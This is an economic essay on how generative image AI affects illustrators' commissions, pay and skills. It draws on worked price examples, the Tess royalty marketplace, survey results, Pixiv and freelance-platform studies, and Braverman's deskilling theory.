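Suppose the magazine used to pay the illustrator £1,000. It now spends £80 on a picture worth £400 less to it than hers, so it is £520 better off. She loses £1,000. If she fills the two days with other work at £350 a day, her net loss is £300, which is the rent she used to earn on her style, and the magazine gains more than she loses. If she has no other work, she loses £480 more than the magazine gains. The second outcome is quite realistic for the many illustrators who are short of paid days.

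The developer gets only about £4 of the £80. If only one company's generator could imitate her, that company could charge the magazine up to £525 before the magazine went back to her. Competition from other developers and from open models that anyone can run prevents this. OpenAI, for example, charges $30 per million tokens (its units of output) for pictures from its newest image models, regardless of style. Developers make their money from monthly subscriptions and from selling large numbers of cheap pictures, so they can profit without collecting much of any one artist's premium.

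The small website also gains £70, because it pays £80 for a picture worth £150 to it and would previously have had none. Seven such websites together gain £490, slightly more than the £480 that the magazine and the out-of-work illustrator lose between them, but none of that gain goes to the illustrator.

She could also use a generator herself. If it let her finish the cover in half a day and the magazine liked the result just as much, she could accept £480 and earn more per day than before. She would then need four times as many commissions to fill her week, and other illustrators could undercut her by working the same way. An employee may not gain even temporarily. The Chinese concept artist who went from one drawing a week to three a day still earned almost the same salary.

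### A tool for clients or for everyone?

Porquet and colleagues argue that style imitation does more to optimise clients' supply chains than to support artists' creativity. It makes pictures cheaper, faster to get and easier to replace, as a manufacturer tries to do with its inputs, because the client no longer depends on one person's schedule or taste. The illustrators in the study found little use for models of their own work, but such a model may satisfy a client who just wants more pictures with the same look.

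One illustrator said a client who wanted 30 images in two weeks was "prompting me like an AI". She thought her clients were also "dependent on me not being an AI", because they wanted the same feeling across subjects that needed different treatment.

The magazine in the example behaves as Porquet and colleagues would expect, since it accepts a picture it likes less in order to save £920. However, their study included no clients and no records of what clients buy. Their claim that artists can't use such models in meaningful ways also looks too broad, because many of the Chinese painters now use generators, though seldom to copy their own finished style.

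Clients may also have a reason to keep artists in work. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) models an online platform that buys work from people and also generates its own. AI reduces the platform's demand for human work but does not eliminate it, because subscribers want some of that work and the AI needs it as training data. Unlike the platform, a client such as a drinks company doesn't train models, so it can leave the cost of keeping artists in business to others.

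Porquet's description fits private users least. During the craze for Ghibli-style pictures, Fortune (2025) quoted a user who was thinking of printing one and hanging it on the wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the trend in a podcast interview that April. He called the democratisation of content creation "a big net win for society" but admitted it was not a complete win, according to Geo News' *Altman defends AI art after Ghibli outcry, terms it 'net win'* (2025). Kumar's *'Big net win for society' says Sam Altman* (2025) reports his reasoning that lower barriers let more people contribute to society.

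The best test of this argument comes from a stock library with nearly 500 million images and videos. It began accepting AI images in December 2022 but banned them from markets that mainly served editorial users. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam could therefore compare markets with and without AI, before and after the change. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports the results:

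| In markets that allowed AI images | Change |
| --- | --- |
| New images per month | up 78% |
| Active sellers per month | up 88% |
| Total sales | up 39% |
| Sellers who did not use AI | down 23% |

Purchases of non-AI images fell, so AI images were partly replacing them. But total sales rose a lot, which is hard to explain if generators only helped existing customers get the same pictures for less. The new images also added variety, and the average quality of non-AI images improved, probably because weaker sellers left.

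This is good evidence that cheap images widen access and that some artists lose out as a result. It isn't evidence about signature styles, because buyers at a stock library choose from finished pictures and rarely want a particular artist. Some of the extra sales may have come from rival libraries, in which case the whole market grew by less than 39%.

Results for books are less encouraging. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used AI detection on the full text of each book and found that AI titles reduced sales of human-written ones. Readers may benefit from variety and lower prices, so the study leaves open whether the net effect is good. Sellers can profit from volume even if hardly anyone wants a particular work. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) points out that a million songs with one stream each are worth as much as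 one song with a million streams. In Zhang and Zhang's model, more AI content always makes people better off overall when buyers can search through it easily, but too much makes them worse off when searching is hard.

Altman's argument also defends generators in general better than it defends copying named artists. When OpenAI released its new image tool in March 2025, it made the tool refuse requests for the style of a living artist. According to the San Antonio Observer's *Artists and Illustrators Speak Out*, NBC News found that the tool refused to imitate Hollie Mengert or the cartoonist Sarah Andersen but still made Ghibli pictures as long as the user did not name Hayao Miyazaki. Someone who wants a cheerful website header can get one without using Mengert's name. Most of the benefits of access would therefore remain under a ban on imitating individual living artists, if such a ban could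 work.

### What an artist's name adds

Some buyers seem to value a particular artist's look, even when a machine produced it. In *Generative AI and Artists*, Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023) began with about 1.5 million different Stable Diffusion prompts, almost 46% of which named an artist. The digital artist Loish appeared twice in the list of the most common names, once under her real name, Lois van Baarle.

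The researchers took 50,000 prompts that contained no names, added one of the 50 most popular artists' names to each, and generated pictures with and without it. Paid workers compared 5,000 pairs of pictures, and a model trained on their choices predicted which picture people would prefer in each of the 50,000 pairs. Pictures generated with an artist's name got 50.9% of the predicted preferences, against 49.1% for the others. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many pairs, but a client would be unlikely to pay for it.

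Choosing the artist matters more. In another experiment, 200 people imagined they were shopping for a t-shirt and chose between generated designs at prices from $9.99 to $19.99. From their choices, the researchers estimated how much more a shirt in each style could cost before an average shopper would prefer the plain version:

| Artist named in the prompt | Extra amount a shopper would pay |
| --- | --- |
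| Alphonse Mucha | $7.52 |
| Ansel Adams | $3.44 |
| Shinichiro Watanabe | $2.12 |
| Frida Kahlo | −$2.71 |

Only the estimates for Mucha and Adams are clearly different from zero. In a second experiment, 168 people chose between pieces of wall art priced from $14.99 to $49.99. Naming an artist in the prompt added $4.67 on average, but the figure ranged from about −$10 to $20. A shop that sold 1,000 such prints could earn up to $4,670 more by charging higher prices for the style.

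The second experiment also told shoppers how the artist would be paid. They valued a print more if the artist got a percentage of each sale than if the artist got nothing. A promise that the AI had used no artist's style also made prints more attractive, but a flat fee for training had no clear effect. Asked directly, 87% agreed that an artist should be fairly compensated if AI uses their style to create new art. David Schweidel, one of the researchers, told Goizueta Business School's *AI Art* that he was "a bit surprised" people would pay more for this.

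Nobody in these experiments spent any money, so the results may overstate what people would pay for an artist's style. The names went into the prompts, so the extra value probably came from how the pictures looked rather than the artists' reputations. Mucha, whose name added the most value in the t-shirt test, died in 1939, so copying his style can't take commissions from him. The name of an illustrator known mainly to art directors might add much less.

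### Selling a model of your own style

In a TED interview, Altman said it would be "cool" if artists could opt in and earn money when users asked for their styles, as The Decoder's *Paying artists for AI art would be 'cool'* reports. Kapwing, an online video-editing company, was already trying this. In May 2024 it launched Tess, a marketplace of generators fine-tuned on the work of consenting artists. Subscribers paid to use the generators, and each artist was due half the revenue from the one based on her work. In a promotional interview with CanvasRebel, Tess suggested that this passive income could make up for the work artists had lost, and perhaps exceed it.

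Tess fell far short of this, and Kapwing closed it in January 2026, publishing the figures in Tess.Design's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art*. In 20 months the marketplace had 142 customers and $12,172 in revenue. It paid $18,000 in advances, at $300 to $4,000 per artist, and no artist earned anything beyond the advance. Tess had said at launch that it had already paid more than $15,500 in royalties, but these must have been mostly or entirely advances.

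Without the advances, the artists would have shared half the revenue, which comes to $164 each, or $8 a month, if divided equally among about 37 of them. To earn the median wage of American fine artists, $55,490, from her half share, an artist would have needed customers to spend about $111,000 a year on her model, roughly fifteen times Tess's total revenue in an average year. Even the largest advance, $4,000, was only a modest bonus over nearly two years.

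Tess struggled to recruit artists as well as customers. It emailed 325 artists, mostly high-end editorial illustrators, and 6.5% agreed to join. All eleven agencies it approached said no. Some artists rejected AI on principle, and some feared what other artists would say about them. Others worried about losing control of their style; one did not want a cigarette brand to use it. Those who joined mostly wanted passive income or hoped to hand over repetitive jobs such as wine labels and gift tags.

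Kapwing blames hostility among artists, its own divided attention and unresolved copyright lawsuits. The pricing rule suggests another problem, because a client will pay no more for a licensed imitation than the price of an unlicensed one plus whatever the licence is worth to it. Unlicensed imitations cost almost nothing, so Tess was in effect selling legal safety and a clear conscience. Yet a large American media company that was close to signing pulled out because its lawyers thought any AI licensing product was too risky.

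Tess's legal theory was that an artist owned the copyright in pictures made by her model because they had her style. That was always doubtful in the United States, where copyright does not protect style and the Copyright Office doesn't treat prompts alone as authorship. If courts made unlicensed imitation riskier, a licence would be worth more and a similar marketplace might do better. Tess's failure is therefore weaker evidence about whether clients would ever pay for a licence than about what they will pay while unlicensed imitation is nearly free.

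### Getting paid for training data

An artist can also license her pictures to a company that trains a general model. Shutterstock, a stock library, has a fund that pays contributors for such licensing. These payments bring artists income, but they can also speed up the loss of their sales, according to Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*.

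In their model, a platform sells work by two creators, one better than the other, alongside AI images trained on both. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her. Suppose staying costs the weaker creator £300 a year, and the platform pays each creator 30% of the revenue from her own work. If the platform pays nothing for training data, she needs £1,000 of sales to break even, so it has to set prices that keep her sales up. If it also splits 30% of its AI revenue equally between the two creators, £2,000 of AI sales gives her £300 even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human work and let AI images take all her customers.

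Both creators are better off than they were without compensation. Buyers are worse off, because human work costs more and the platform charges as much as it can for AI images. The weaker creator no longer sells pictures and instead supplies training data, which may not be the work she wanted to do.

The result depends on the platform losing something when she leaves. It applies to a library that needs new pictures or has to renew its licences, but not to a developer that already has a copy of her portfolio and a model trained on it. Two creators sharing a fund would also each get more than thousands would. Paying each of the 62,000 sellers in Goldberg and Lam's sample $1,000 a year would cost a platform $62 million annually. Luo and colleagues find that if a platform paid creators by how much their work improved the AI, those who contributed little might not earn enough to stay.

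### Handmade pictures

Some illustrators would rather sell their work as human-made, which can't truthfully be said of a generator's images. In January 2026, the French luxury brand Hermès launched a website with sea creatures drawn by the Paris illustrator Linda Merad. The brand wanted to create "the impression that the art was made by a human", she said in Fast Company's *Hermès' hand-illustrated website is the ultimate luxury* (2026).

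Linda Merad had taken up lithography, in which the artist draws on stone, as a hobby in 2021, and Hermès liked its texture. But she got the brief in November with a mid-December deadline, so she drew in pen and India ink as the best compromise, according to It's Nice That's *Step inside Linda Merad's whimsical and poetic illustrated universe for Hermès* (2026). A generator can also imitate paper grain and uneven lines, but Merad would not have drawn them.

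Human-made illustration may be worth far more to a luxury brand than the illustrator's fee, because a cheap-looking picture can damage the whole brand. City AM's *Gucci sparks backlash with AI-generated ads ahead of fashion week* reports that followers had recently called Valentino's AI adverts "lazy" and "embarrassing". Meanwhile, the high-street chain Zara was using AI-generated models. Hermès values human work, but that doesn't protect any particular artist. nss magazine reports that the brand later gave the job of illustrating its website to someone else, Sarah Martinon.

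Other illustrators are trying the same approach with less famous clients. Paul Ryding told Creative Boom that he now advertises his work as "handcrafted" and "human-made", and that he has never been busier in 25 years of freelancing. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* says agencies have been signing printmakers, and that artists who work on paper can sell the originals too. This evidence comes mostly from artists and agents who have reason to promote human work. Creative Boom also heard from Sasha Lsrblst, who has worked for Adobe and was considering another career for the first time in 16 years.

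A premium for human work lasts only as long as buyers can tell which work is human. ProMarket's article draws on three studies of music, in which consumers preferred the AI tracks until they learned that AI had made them. Makridis argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that credible evidence of a work's origin therefore becomes economically important. If a client would pay £500 extra for a handmade picture but suspects that one in four illustrators who promise one is lying, the promise is worth only £375 to the client, and each honest illustrator loses £125. An original drawing is more convincing than a promise, but it takes longer to make and store, and a client who only needs a file may not want it.

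### Ideas instead of finish

Illustrators can also try to charge for ideas. The art director Amber Day told Creative Boom that her clients now care more about message and voice than drawing style, because styles have become so easy to replicate. Mohamed Danawi, who runs the agency Illozoo, has noticed more requests for illustrators who can tell stories and solve conceptual problems. If they are right, even a distinctive style may no longer be enough when it is mainly attractive on the surface.

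One of Porquet's illustrators was relaxed about this. In the 1980s, he said, you needed a disc to get ten fonts on your computer. Now everyone has all the fonts they could want, and people still make terrible design choices. He thought taste and intention would stay scarce in the same way. AI Central cites a study from Dalarna University in Sweden, in which image and text models were given each other's output and soon settled into a few generic styles. But nobody in that study chose between the results, whereas a client with good taste could reject the dull ones.

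Some clients paid illustrators for ideas before generative AI, as the New Yorker did when it hired JooHee Yoon. In advertising and branding, though, the studio usually works out the concept before it hires an artist, so an illustrator who wants to sell ideas there has to compete with the studios that hire her.

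## What has happened to artists' work and pay since 2022?

Many illustrators and photographers say they have lost jobs to generative AI since 2022, and artists on several websites have posted or sold less work. Yet American labour statistics show no collapse in artists' earnings. These findings could all be true, because surveys, websites and government statistics cover different people and measure different things.

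### What British illustrators report

In a 2026 Association of Illustrators survey of British illustrators, 46% of the 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose to use a generator, up from 32% in 2025, according to the Beijing News (新京报) article *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). In a 2024 Society of Authors survey, a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The share was higher in each successive year, though the two organisations surveyed different people.

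Anyone who has lost a job to AI will keep answering yes, so the share can hardly fall. If the same people had replied in 2025 and 2026, about one in five of those who answered no in 2025 would have lost their first job to AI by 2026. A lost £100 sketch also counts the same as a lost £10,000 campaign.

Some illustrators could estimate what they had lost over the past year. More than half of them put it at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The typical loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, which is a lot for people whose median self-employed income was £12,500 in the Glasgow survey. Isabelle Doran, in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, gives a much higher average of £9,262 for 2025, but a few very large losses can pull an average up a long way. (Doran runs the Association of Photographers, whose own survey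 has similar problems.)

More than half of the illustrators had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and 22% reported that their income from it had fallen by more than half. The association warns against blaming AI for all of the decline, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years.

The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026) reports that the survey also found changes in "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out". Almost a third of the illustrators had come under pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had to deliver faster. AI images had appeared in briefs or moodboards for 62%, and clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Corrêa de Brito's *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026) reports that comics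 artists got such jobs too. Redrawing AI images is paid work, so illustrators can lose one kind of job to AI and gain another, though they may not want the new work.

Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. They may depend more on lower-paid, less secure jobs, or those who had lost work may have been especially keen to reply. A change in the proportion of marginalised respondents can't explain the rise since 2025, because even the less affected group was above the 2025 figure of 32%.

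### Who chooses to reply

Anyone could share the link to the Association of Illustrators' survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, and the association asked people to send it to illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates. Its invitation listed reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation among the effects that some illustrators were already seeing. The association said it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. It also welcomed replies from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

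This self-selection can make a large difference. If illustrators who had lost work were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, a true rate of 22% would produce the reported 46%. On the same assumption, the true rate in 2025 would have been about 14%, so the rise is real if the bias was similar in both years. More replies, which the invitation said would strengthen the evidence, reduce random error but don't correct for an unrepresentative mix of people.

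Surveys elsewhere have produced very different figures. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports an online survey by the Freelance League of Japan, whose respondents included manga artists and illustrators. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports a smaller survey that the newspaper Nikkei ran with a freelancers' association in spring 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* allows a comparison with novelists.

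| People surveyed | Replies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK photographers | about 600 | 58% had lost commissioned work to AI |
| UK illustrators | 549 | 46% had lost work to AI |
| UK novelists | 258 | 39% said AI had reduced their income |
| Japanese creators (Nikkei) | about 300 | 22% had lost income to AI in the past year |
| Japanese creators (Freelance League) | almost 25,000 | 12% had lost income to AI in the past year |

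The two Japanese surveys measured much the same thing, but one figure is nearly twice the other. In the larger survey, 9.3% of respondents had lost between a tenth and half of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. The Japanese figures don't show that AI has done less damage there than in Britain, because losing income is a stricter test than losing a commission. A freelancer who loses one commission may make up the income with another.

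In the Illustratoren Organisation's *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025), a survey of 856 German illustrators, 63% said they could feel the effects of image generators, up from 23% in 2023. Yet more than half had raised their hourly rates or planned to, and the share who had already raised them was larger than in 2023. Among those working 35 hours a week or less, 58% wanted more illustration work, and the most common obstacle was a shortage of commissions. Hourly rates can therefore rise even while illustrators struggle to find enough work.

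### How photographers can lose work and earn more

The Association of Photographers surveyed its roughly 3,000 members in January 2025 and again a year later, when about 600 replied. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that 58% had lost commissioned work to AI in both years, but the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. Yet respondents' income had risen by 10%, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

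These results are compatible, because photographers who report a loss are comparing their income with what they would otherwise have earned. Suppose a photographer earned £40,000 last year. This year, clients use AI for £15,000 of work they would have given her, and she finds £19,000 of new work elsewhere. She has lost £15,000 to AI, but her income has risen by 10% to £44,000, though she may have worked longer hours to earn it.

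The average can also rise while many photographers do worse. One member said their turnover had fallen by more than 60%, so others must have done well. The survey would have missed low earners who had given up photography and left the association.

Other figures from the association are harder to reconcile. Videomaker reports that members licensed an average of 10,500 commissioned images each in 2025 and 4,800 in 2026. If income rose by 10% over the same period, photographers earned about 2.4 times as much per image. They may have lost mostly low-priced bulk work, but it seems at least as likely that different people replied each year or that many were guessing. The averages also show a fall of 54%, although the association announced 65%. Doran writes that 30% of members had lost work by September 2024 and that this had increased "by 21 per cent" by February 2025. That would make the February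 figure 36%, or 51% if Doran meant percentage points, rather than 58%.

PetaPixel also reports a total loss of £1,012 million. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release for a campaign by five creators' organisations, puts the number of professional photographers in the UK at about 50,000, and the total matches a loss of £34,900 each for 58% of them. The association seems to have assumed that all British photographers lose work as often, and lose as much, as the 600 or so members who chose to reply. Those members lost only about £12 million in total. The press release also says that income is "down by 142%", which would make it negative. In fact, the average reported loss had risen by 142%.

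### Fewer pictures on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used records from Pixiv, the largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. These records cover all the site's users, including those who would never answer a survey about AI. On 3 October 2022, an American company released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this kind of picture and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had made about 22% of the new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of the new comics. A comic has to keep a character's hair and clothes the same in every panel, and the generator kept changing them.

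This gave the researchers a comparison group. Comic artists used the same website and dealt with the same seasons and fashions as illustrators, but faced much less competition from AI. The effect on illustrators' uploads is roughly

(illustrators' uploads after ÷ before) ÷ (comic artists' uploads after ÷ before) − 1

If illustrators' uploads had fallen by 20% and comic artists' by 11%, for example, the effect would be 0.80 ÷ 0.89 − 1, or about −10%. The comparison works only if both groups' uploads would have changed at the same rate without the generator. They had moved together over the eight months before the launch.

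The data cover nearly 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who were already posting before the launch. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators posted 10.1% less than they otherwise would have, after allowing for each artist's usual output and the changing popularity of franchises such as Pokémon. The average illustrator had posted about one and a half pictures a month, so the drop amounts to roughly one picture each over the six months studied.

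Uploads by commercial illustrators, whose posts mostly linked to sites where people could pay them, fell 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists. Uploads by other illustrators fell 9.4% relative to those of non-commercial comic artists. Kim and colleagues conclude that commercial illustrators suffered more, but the larger figure isn't good evidence that they cut back more, because commercial comic artists' uploads had grown by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. The same estimates imply that commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6% better than those of other illustrators.

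Illustrators also lost attention. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and after the launch, illustrations received fewer new bookmarks each month relative to comics. This can cost artists money, because they use free pictures to attract people who may then pay for a monthly subscription or commission a drawing.

AI illustrations competed seriously for that attention. In its first three months online, an illustration made without AI got about 75 bookmarks a month, while an AI illustration by an established user got 63. Newcomers who mainly used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, roughly ten times as many as the established illustrators.

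Kim and colleagues also measured AI's presence in each franchise by dividing the number of AI pictures posted after the launch by the number of human pictures posted before it. Illustrators lost more bookmarks and cut their uploads more in franchises where this ratio was higher. This suggests that competition from AI pictures was part of the cause, as well as a general dislike of AI.

Some artists changed their subjects. The 15% of illustrators whose usual descriptive tags most resembled those on AI pictures began to use such tags less. The 15% who worked on the most affected franchises began to cover more franchises, for example by drawing characters from Naruto as well as Pokémon. The other 85% did neither. Covering more franchises is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it works against becoming known for one thing.

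The 10.1% could be too low. Artists dropped out of the data after their last picture, so someone who quit for good in October isn't counted as posting nothing in November. AI may also have discouraged some comic artists, which would narrow the gap between the groups. But some illustrators may have only stopped showing their work in public. This seems especially likely on DeviantArt, another art site, which added a generator in November 2022 and by default let artists' pictures be used for training. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found that digital artists there then published 21% fewer works, compared with makers of crafts. They may have been working as much as ever but keeping their pictures away from the generator.

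Neither study measures income. Kim and colleagues' analysis also covers only the period up to March 2023, because Pixiv soon afterwards restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI pictures.

### Freelance marketplaces and a stock library

Records from freelance marketplaces come closer to measuring pay. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for individual jobs. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, freelancers in design, image editing and art got 3.7% fewer jobs a month and earned 9.4% less than if they had followed the trend in less affected fields. This implies that they earned about 6% less per job. A good track record gave freelancers no protection, and there were signs that the most successful lost more.

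In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analysed more than a million job adverts that clients posted on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After image generators appeared, adverts for image creation fell by 17% relative to adverts for work that AI could not easily do. Writing and coding adverts fell by 21% after the release of ChatGPT.

These two studies are some of the best evidence that generators took paid work from people. But they cover sites where clients post jobs and wait for offers, and those clients usually want a competent logo or banner at a good price. An art director who already has one illustrator in mind has no reason to advertise there. The studies also end in 2023, before generators could work reliably from reference pictures.

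Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, estimated the 23% fall in the number of sellers who didn't use AI at the stock library. Their comparison markets mainly served editorial users, whose demand may have been changing for unrelated reasons. Customers and sellers could also move between markets, which would exaggerate the difference between those markets.

It is still unclear whether better artists are safer. Weaker sellers seem to have left the stock library, but the most successful freelancers on Upwork may have lost more than others. On Pixiv, the 1% of illustrators who had posted the most cut back the most, though they weren't necessarily the most skilled.

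### Wages, hours and job adverts

In *The labor market effect of generative artificial intelligence on artists* (Journal of Cultural Economics, 2026), the economist Christos Makridis used labour statistics, which cover far more kinds of work than any one website, to compare American artistic occupations before and after late 2022. He ranked the occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. He reasoned that if AI was cutting artists' pay, it should have cut pay most in the highest-ranked occupations.

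Makridis used employers' payroll data, a household survey that includes self-employed people, and a survey of how workers use AI. He reports in a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International that earnings in occupations more exposed to AI didn't fall sharply relative to the others. Most estimated effects were close to zero, and a few were slightly positive. Some estimates suggested weaker employment growth, but this depended on how he calculated them. Writing for the polling company Gallup, he concludes that early data "do not show a collapse in artistic work".

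AI exposure was more clearly linked to working hours than to earnings. One explanation he offers is that AI leads people to try more versions and spend more time coordinating, without immediately raising average pay. If someone goes from 40 hours a week to 44 for the same money, their hourly pay falls by 9% but their annual earnings don't change. A survey of 1,033 creative workers by Envato, which sells stock materials and AI tools, fits this explanation. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58% used AI every day but only one in four had gained financially, even though Envato presumably had a commercial interest in a better result.

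The ranking is a weakness for studying illustrators because it is based on what language models can do. A job that consists mostly of drawing may rank low even if image generators are taking much of its work. Illustrators could then end up in the less exposed group, where a fall in their pay would make the more exposed group look better by comparison. Makridis warns against treating his results as reassurance. Clients can cut contracts and bargain harder with freelancers well before the effect appears in average wages.

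Job adverts are more encouraging, at least in Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026). It compares two sets of American adverts about six months apart and finds that demand for dedicated creative roles rose and more employers asked for AI skills. Adobe sells generators and other software to creative workers, so it benefits if they believe AI is good for their careers. Six months is also too short to tell a trend from a seasonal change. Even over a longer period, adverts can increase because people keep leaving their jobs, and adverts for salaried designers don't show how many book covers publishers commission from freelancers.

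### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from who is counted. Suppose a country has 40 employed artists on £50,000 a year and 60 freelancers on £15,000. AI costs 28 of the freelancers £2,500 each, a sixth of their income, while the employees get a 3.5% pay rise. A survey of the freelancers would find that nearly half had lost money to AI. Payroll data, which cover only employees, would show only the pay rise. A household survey of all 100 artists would find average income unchanged at £29,000, because the employees gained the same £70,000 that the freelancers lost.

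The stock library's total sales rose even as many non-AI sellers left, so the total hid losses. American fine artists' pay could similarly look stable if those with regular jobs did well and struggling freelancers moved into other work.

The methods also differ in how well they separate AI's effect from other causes. Illustrators' incomes were falling long before 2022, and an illustrator who gets fewer emails from publishers can't easily tell whether the reason is AI, smaller budgets or a change in fashion, because clients rarely explain why they didn't hire her. She may blame AI for a job that went to a cheaper illustrator, or never hear about one that went to a generator. The website studies avoid much of this guesswork by using a comparison group, but they can detect only differences between groups, so they would find no effect if AI had hurt every kind of artist equally.

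The studies also cover different periods. Those of Pixiv, DeviantArt and the freelance marketplaces mostly describe the first year or so after the first popular generators appeared, whereas the British surveys run to 2026. The surveys have weaker methods, but they are the only evidence here of how illustrators have fared since generators became much better, and the share reporting lost work has grown. The evidence suggests that freelancers have lost a noticeable amount of work to generators, especially cheap and generic work, but that artists' pay has not so far collapsed in general. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much income illustrators as a whole have lost.

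### Losses from style imitation

We know even less about how much of the lost work went to imitations of particular artists. The surveys count an illustrator's job as lost to AI whether the client generated a picture in her style, in somebody else's or in no recognisable style. In the photographers' survey, 94.6% knew that users could reproduce their style with a generator, but that figure doesn't measure how many lost jobs to such imitations.

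The Pixiv study measures competition over subjects, not styles. Almost three-quarters of the illustrations it covered were based on existing characters and stories. An artist who draws Pikachu loses viewers when thousands of AI pictures of Pikachu appear, whether or not any of them look like her work. To detect style imitation, the researchers would have needed to know whose style each AI picture resembled.

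Comic artists were protected because the generator couldn't keep a character consistent; having a signature style had little to do with it. That protection may already have weakened, since generators have become better at continuing from reference pictures. By 2026, comic artists were among those telling the Association of Illustrators that they had lost work to AI.

A signature style may still protect the commissions that depend on it, but the marketplace and stock library studies can't be used to test this because they mostly cover buyers who weren't looking for a particular artist. However, many illustrators with a signature style also take generic jobs when commissions are scarce, and image generators compete directly for those jobs. An illustrator could therefore lose a good part of her income to AI even if nobody imitates her style.

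## Does automation deskill creative work?

Deskilling means reorganising work so that it needs less skill from the worker and gives the worker less control. An illustrator who used to draw posters and now corrects the hands on generated ones still has a job, but she has less control and may earn less. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued that capitalist employers always have a reason to deskill work. His examples come from machine shops, offices and meatpacking plants, and his argument fits some illustrators much better than others.

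### What an employer buys

Braverman starts from the employment contract. A studio that hires an artist for forty hours a week buys her time, without knowing how many pictures it will get or how good they will be. It can work out what a printer costs per page, but the artist's output depends on her training, her mood and how hard she wants to work. The studio therefore has a reason to take control of how she works.

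Braverman's next premise is that people, unlike animals, can split a task between somebody who thinks of it and somebody who carries it out, as when an architect hands plans to builders. He calls the two parts conception and execution. In the late nineteenth century, the engineer Frederick Taylor based a system of management on separating them. He spent 26 years testing how twelve variables, such as tool shape and depth of cut, affected work on a lathe. He put the results into a special slide rule, which his machinists had to follow instead of their own judgement.

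Finally, divided work costs less. Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that when one person does a whole job, the employer has to pay for the skill the hardest part needs, even during the easy parts. An employer who splits the job can pay for only the skill each part needs. American meatpackers later divided the work into more than thirty specialities at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour, and kept the men paid 50 cents on the most delicate cuts.

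Braverman concludes that knowledge of the work collects among a few planners, while most people do simple tasks that somebody else has designed.

Braverman's starting point doesn't fit freelance illustrators, because a magazine buys a picture from them and not a week of their time. He discusses a similar arrangement in early capitalism, the putting-out system, in which merchants gave materials to people who worked at home and paid them for finished goods. The merchant knew what each piece would cost but could not change how people made it. Braverman thought this was only a stage on the way to proper management. It was in most industries, but freelance illustration still largely works this way. An art director can ask for changes to a picture, but she doesn't supervise or time the illustrator's work.

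A client who can generate a picture instead of hiring a freelancer has little reason to reorganise the freelancer's work. Deskilling in Braverman's sense is therefore mainly a danger for employees, and for freelancers who correct what clients have generated.

### The Babbage principle in pounds

Suppose a picture takes ten hours, and two of those hours, spent on the idea and the composition, need a skilled illustrator at £40 an hour. A studio could give the remaining work to assistants, who would take eight hours at £15 an hour, or to an image generator, at about £4 for forty attempts.

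| How the studio makes the picture | Skilled hours | Assistants' hours | Generator | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One illustrator does everything | 10 | 0 | none | £400 |
| Illustrator and assistants | 2 | 8 | none | £200 |
| Illustrator and generator | 2 | 0 | £4 | £84 |
| The same, with an hour of corrections | 3 | 0 | £4 | £124 |

Dividing the work saves £25 on each of the eight easier hours, which halves the cost. Babbage found something similar in English pin-making, where employing only workers who could do every step would have more than doubled the cost of labour. Using the generator costs even less if the skilled illustrator needs less than about three hours to correct its mistakes.

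Twenty pictures a week, at ten hours each, would keep five illustrators busy. If the work is divided, the studio needs one illustrator and four assistants. With the generator and an hour of corrections per picture, it needs one and a half illustrators and no assistants. It would have to sell about 67 pictures a week to keep all five illustrators in work.

The calculation assumes that the eight hours are easier. Pins come out the same whether one person makes them or ten do, but an illustrator makes many of her decisions while she is drawing. The New York illustrator who often dislikes her first sketches finds out what she wants by making them. If assistants or the generator take over the drawing, they also make some of those decisions, so the picture costs the studio less but may turn out differently.

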